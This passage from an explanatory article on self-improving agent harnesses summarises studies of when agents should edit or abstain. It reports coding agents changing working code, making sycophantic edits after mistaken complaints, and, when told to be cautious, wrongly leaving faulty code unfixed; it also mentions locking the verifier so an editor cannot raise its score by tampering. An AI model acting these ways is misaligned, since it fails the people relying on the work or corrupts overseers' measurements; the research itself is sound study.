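ContextEvo also allows exceptions to its rule. If the original harness never used a certain control, the system has no successful runs with it to compare, but it can still propose a change for future testing. This is sensible, since a strict rule would prevent it from ever adding a new component, but it means that some edits don't rest on the main comparison.

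After two rounds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, held-out scores rose by 3.0 to 4.6 percentage points on three benchmarks of long tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the first round lowered held-out scores on two of the three, by 3.1 and 6.1 points. On a set of terminal tasks, removing the comparison across cases lowered the overall score from 44.8% to 42.5% but slightly raised the held-out score, from 43.1% to 44.1%. Removing the replays lowered the held-out score from 43.1% to 35.3%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 26 held-out tasks, with one attempt at each. Every variant could still choose to make no edit, so the results don't measure how much abstention helped.

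### The cost of too much caution

A system that stays unchanged can keep failing for a long time. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied agents that write programs that do a task without calling a language model at each step. The agents improved the programs over several rounds and, in some formats, also wrote checks to detect problems. The researchers then changed the environment but kept the task possible. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original performance.

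The table shows the share of failures that raised no alarm in programs written by Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. The simple rule raises an alarm when the number of successes falls below half its usual level. The last column shows how many unreported failures Codex repaired when the researchers called it without telling it what had changed. These counts include some programs that had no checks.

| Task | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule | Unreported failures repaired |
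|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52% | 7% | 69 of 77 |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55% | 9% | – |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 64% | 8% | 37 of 37 |
| Daily reports in AppWorld | 89% | – | 55 of 55 |
| Craftax, a survival game | 0% | 25% | – |

One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board increased whenever the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

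For most of these failures, better detection would have helped more than better repair. In replays of ten-day deployments, the Seaquest programs achieved 35% of their normal value when nothing called the agent, 46% with their own checks, and 81% with a general monitor that learned what normal runs look like. With the programs' own checks, a perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point. When the researchers told Codex that only its checks would call it back, the share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Given the same instruction, three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld.

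In the arcade games and the online service, the general monitor also reacted to harmless changes, raising alarms for 52% to 69% of the programs that still worked. For the online service, it was still better than the programs' own checks unless each repair session used up the equivalent of more than 3.7 days of normal output.

The decision rule explains why acting was usually right here. Repair raised the Seaquest programs from 5% of their original performance to 81%, a gain of 76 points, while a wrong edit could lose at most the remaining 5 points. If editing has no other downsides, the threshold for acting is 5/81, or about 6%. A wrong edit could do more harm to the accounts team, which still answers most questions correctly. The results also depend on a capable repairer that can test its work in the changed environment. Two weaker models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B, rarely repaired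 the online-service programs, so better alarms helped them much less.

Simply telling an agent to be more cautious can make it miss real faults. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 bug reports about code that already contained the correct fix. The agents changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases. When told to reproduce the bug first and make no change if there was nothing to fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. An instruction to reproduce the bug that didn't mention the option of making no change had no such benefit.

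The researchers also tested 150 cases in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly. With the cautious instruction, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 81.3% of these cases, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6%, up from 77.3%. An agent team that edits itself will often face partly repaired faults, because its own earlier edits may have fixed some cases and missed others.

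### Evidence that favours abstention

Conflicting diagnoses are a reason to lower p. In replay experiments by Canale and Soulis, correcting the step most other models had chosen raised success by an average of 48.1 percentage points, compared with 30.5 points for correcting other steps. Some of this gap may arise because models agree more often on easy failures. Correcting the other steps still helped on average, so disagreement is a better reason to run another test than to rule out a suspected step. Asking the same model again can also reveal conflicting diagnoses. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose a different step in 26% of them.

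A correction that does no better than a placebo replay does not support a lasting edit. If the accounts team succeeds in four of ten replays with a new plan and four of ten with the old one, the planner is probably the wrong place to edit. But in a joint fault, correcting only one of two unlabelled figures also produces no gain, so the system should test likely pairs before it rules out either one.

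Sometimes the likely cause of a failure is in a part that the system isn't allowed to edit. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the editor can't change the verifier, the recording software or the model's settings, which prevents it from raising its score by tampering with them. If one of those is faulty, an edit to the harness can only work around the problem. It is better to refer the case to the person who maintains that part, as CARE does for faults outside the model it trains. ContextEvo also can't fix a weakness in the model itself, and its diagnosing agent has instructions to reject explanations that attribute a failure to one.

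The report of failure may itself be wrong. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that coding agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. Agents given rules to stand firm left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. Before the agent reads a complaint, the paper's method has it record which requirements it has met. With this method, agents made unnecessary edits after 23% to 50% of mistaken complaints and still attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. When an answer key reads $48,200, the accounts team could likewise record the evidence for $48.2 million, including the heading in the original report, before the editor sees the grader's verdict.
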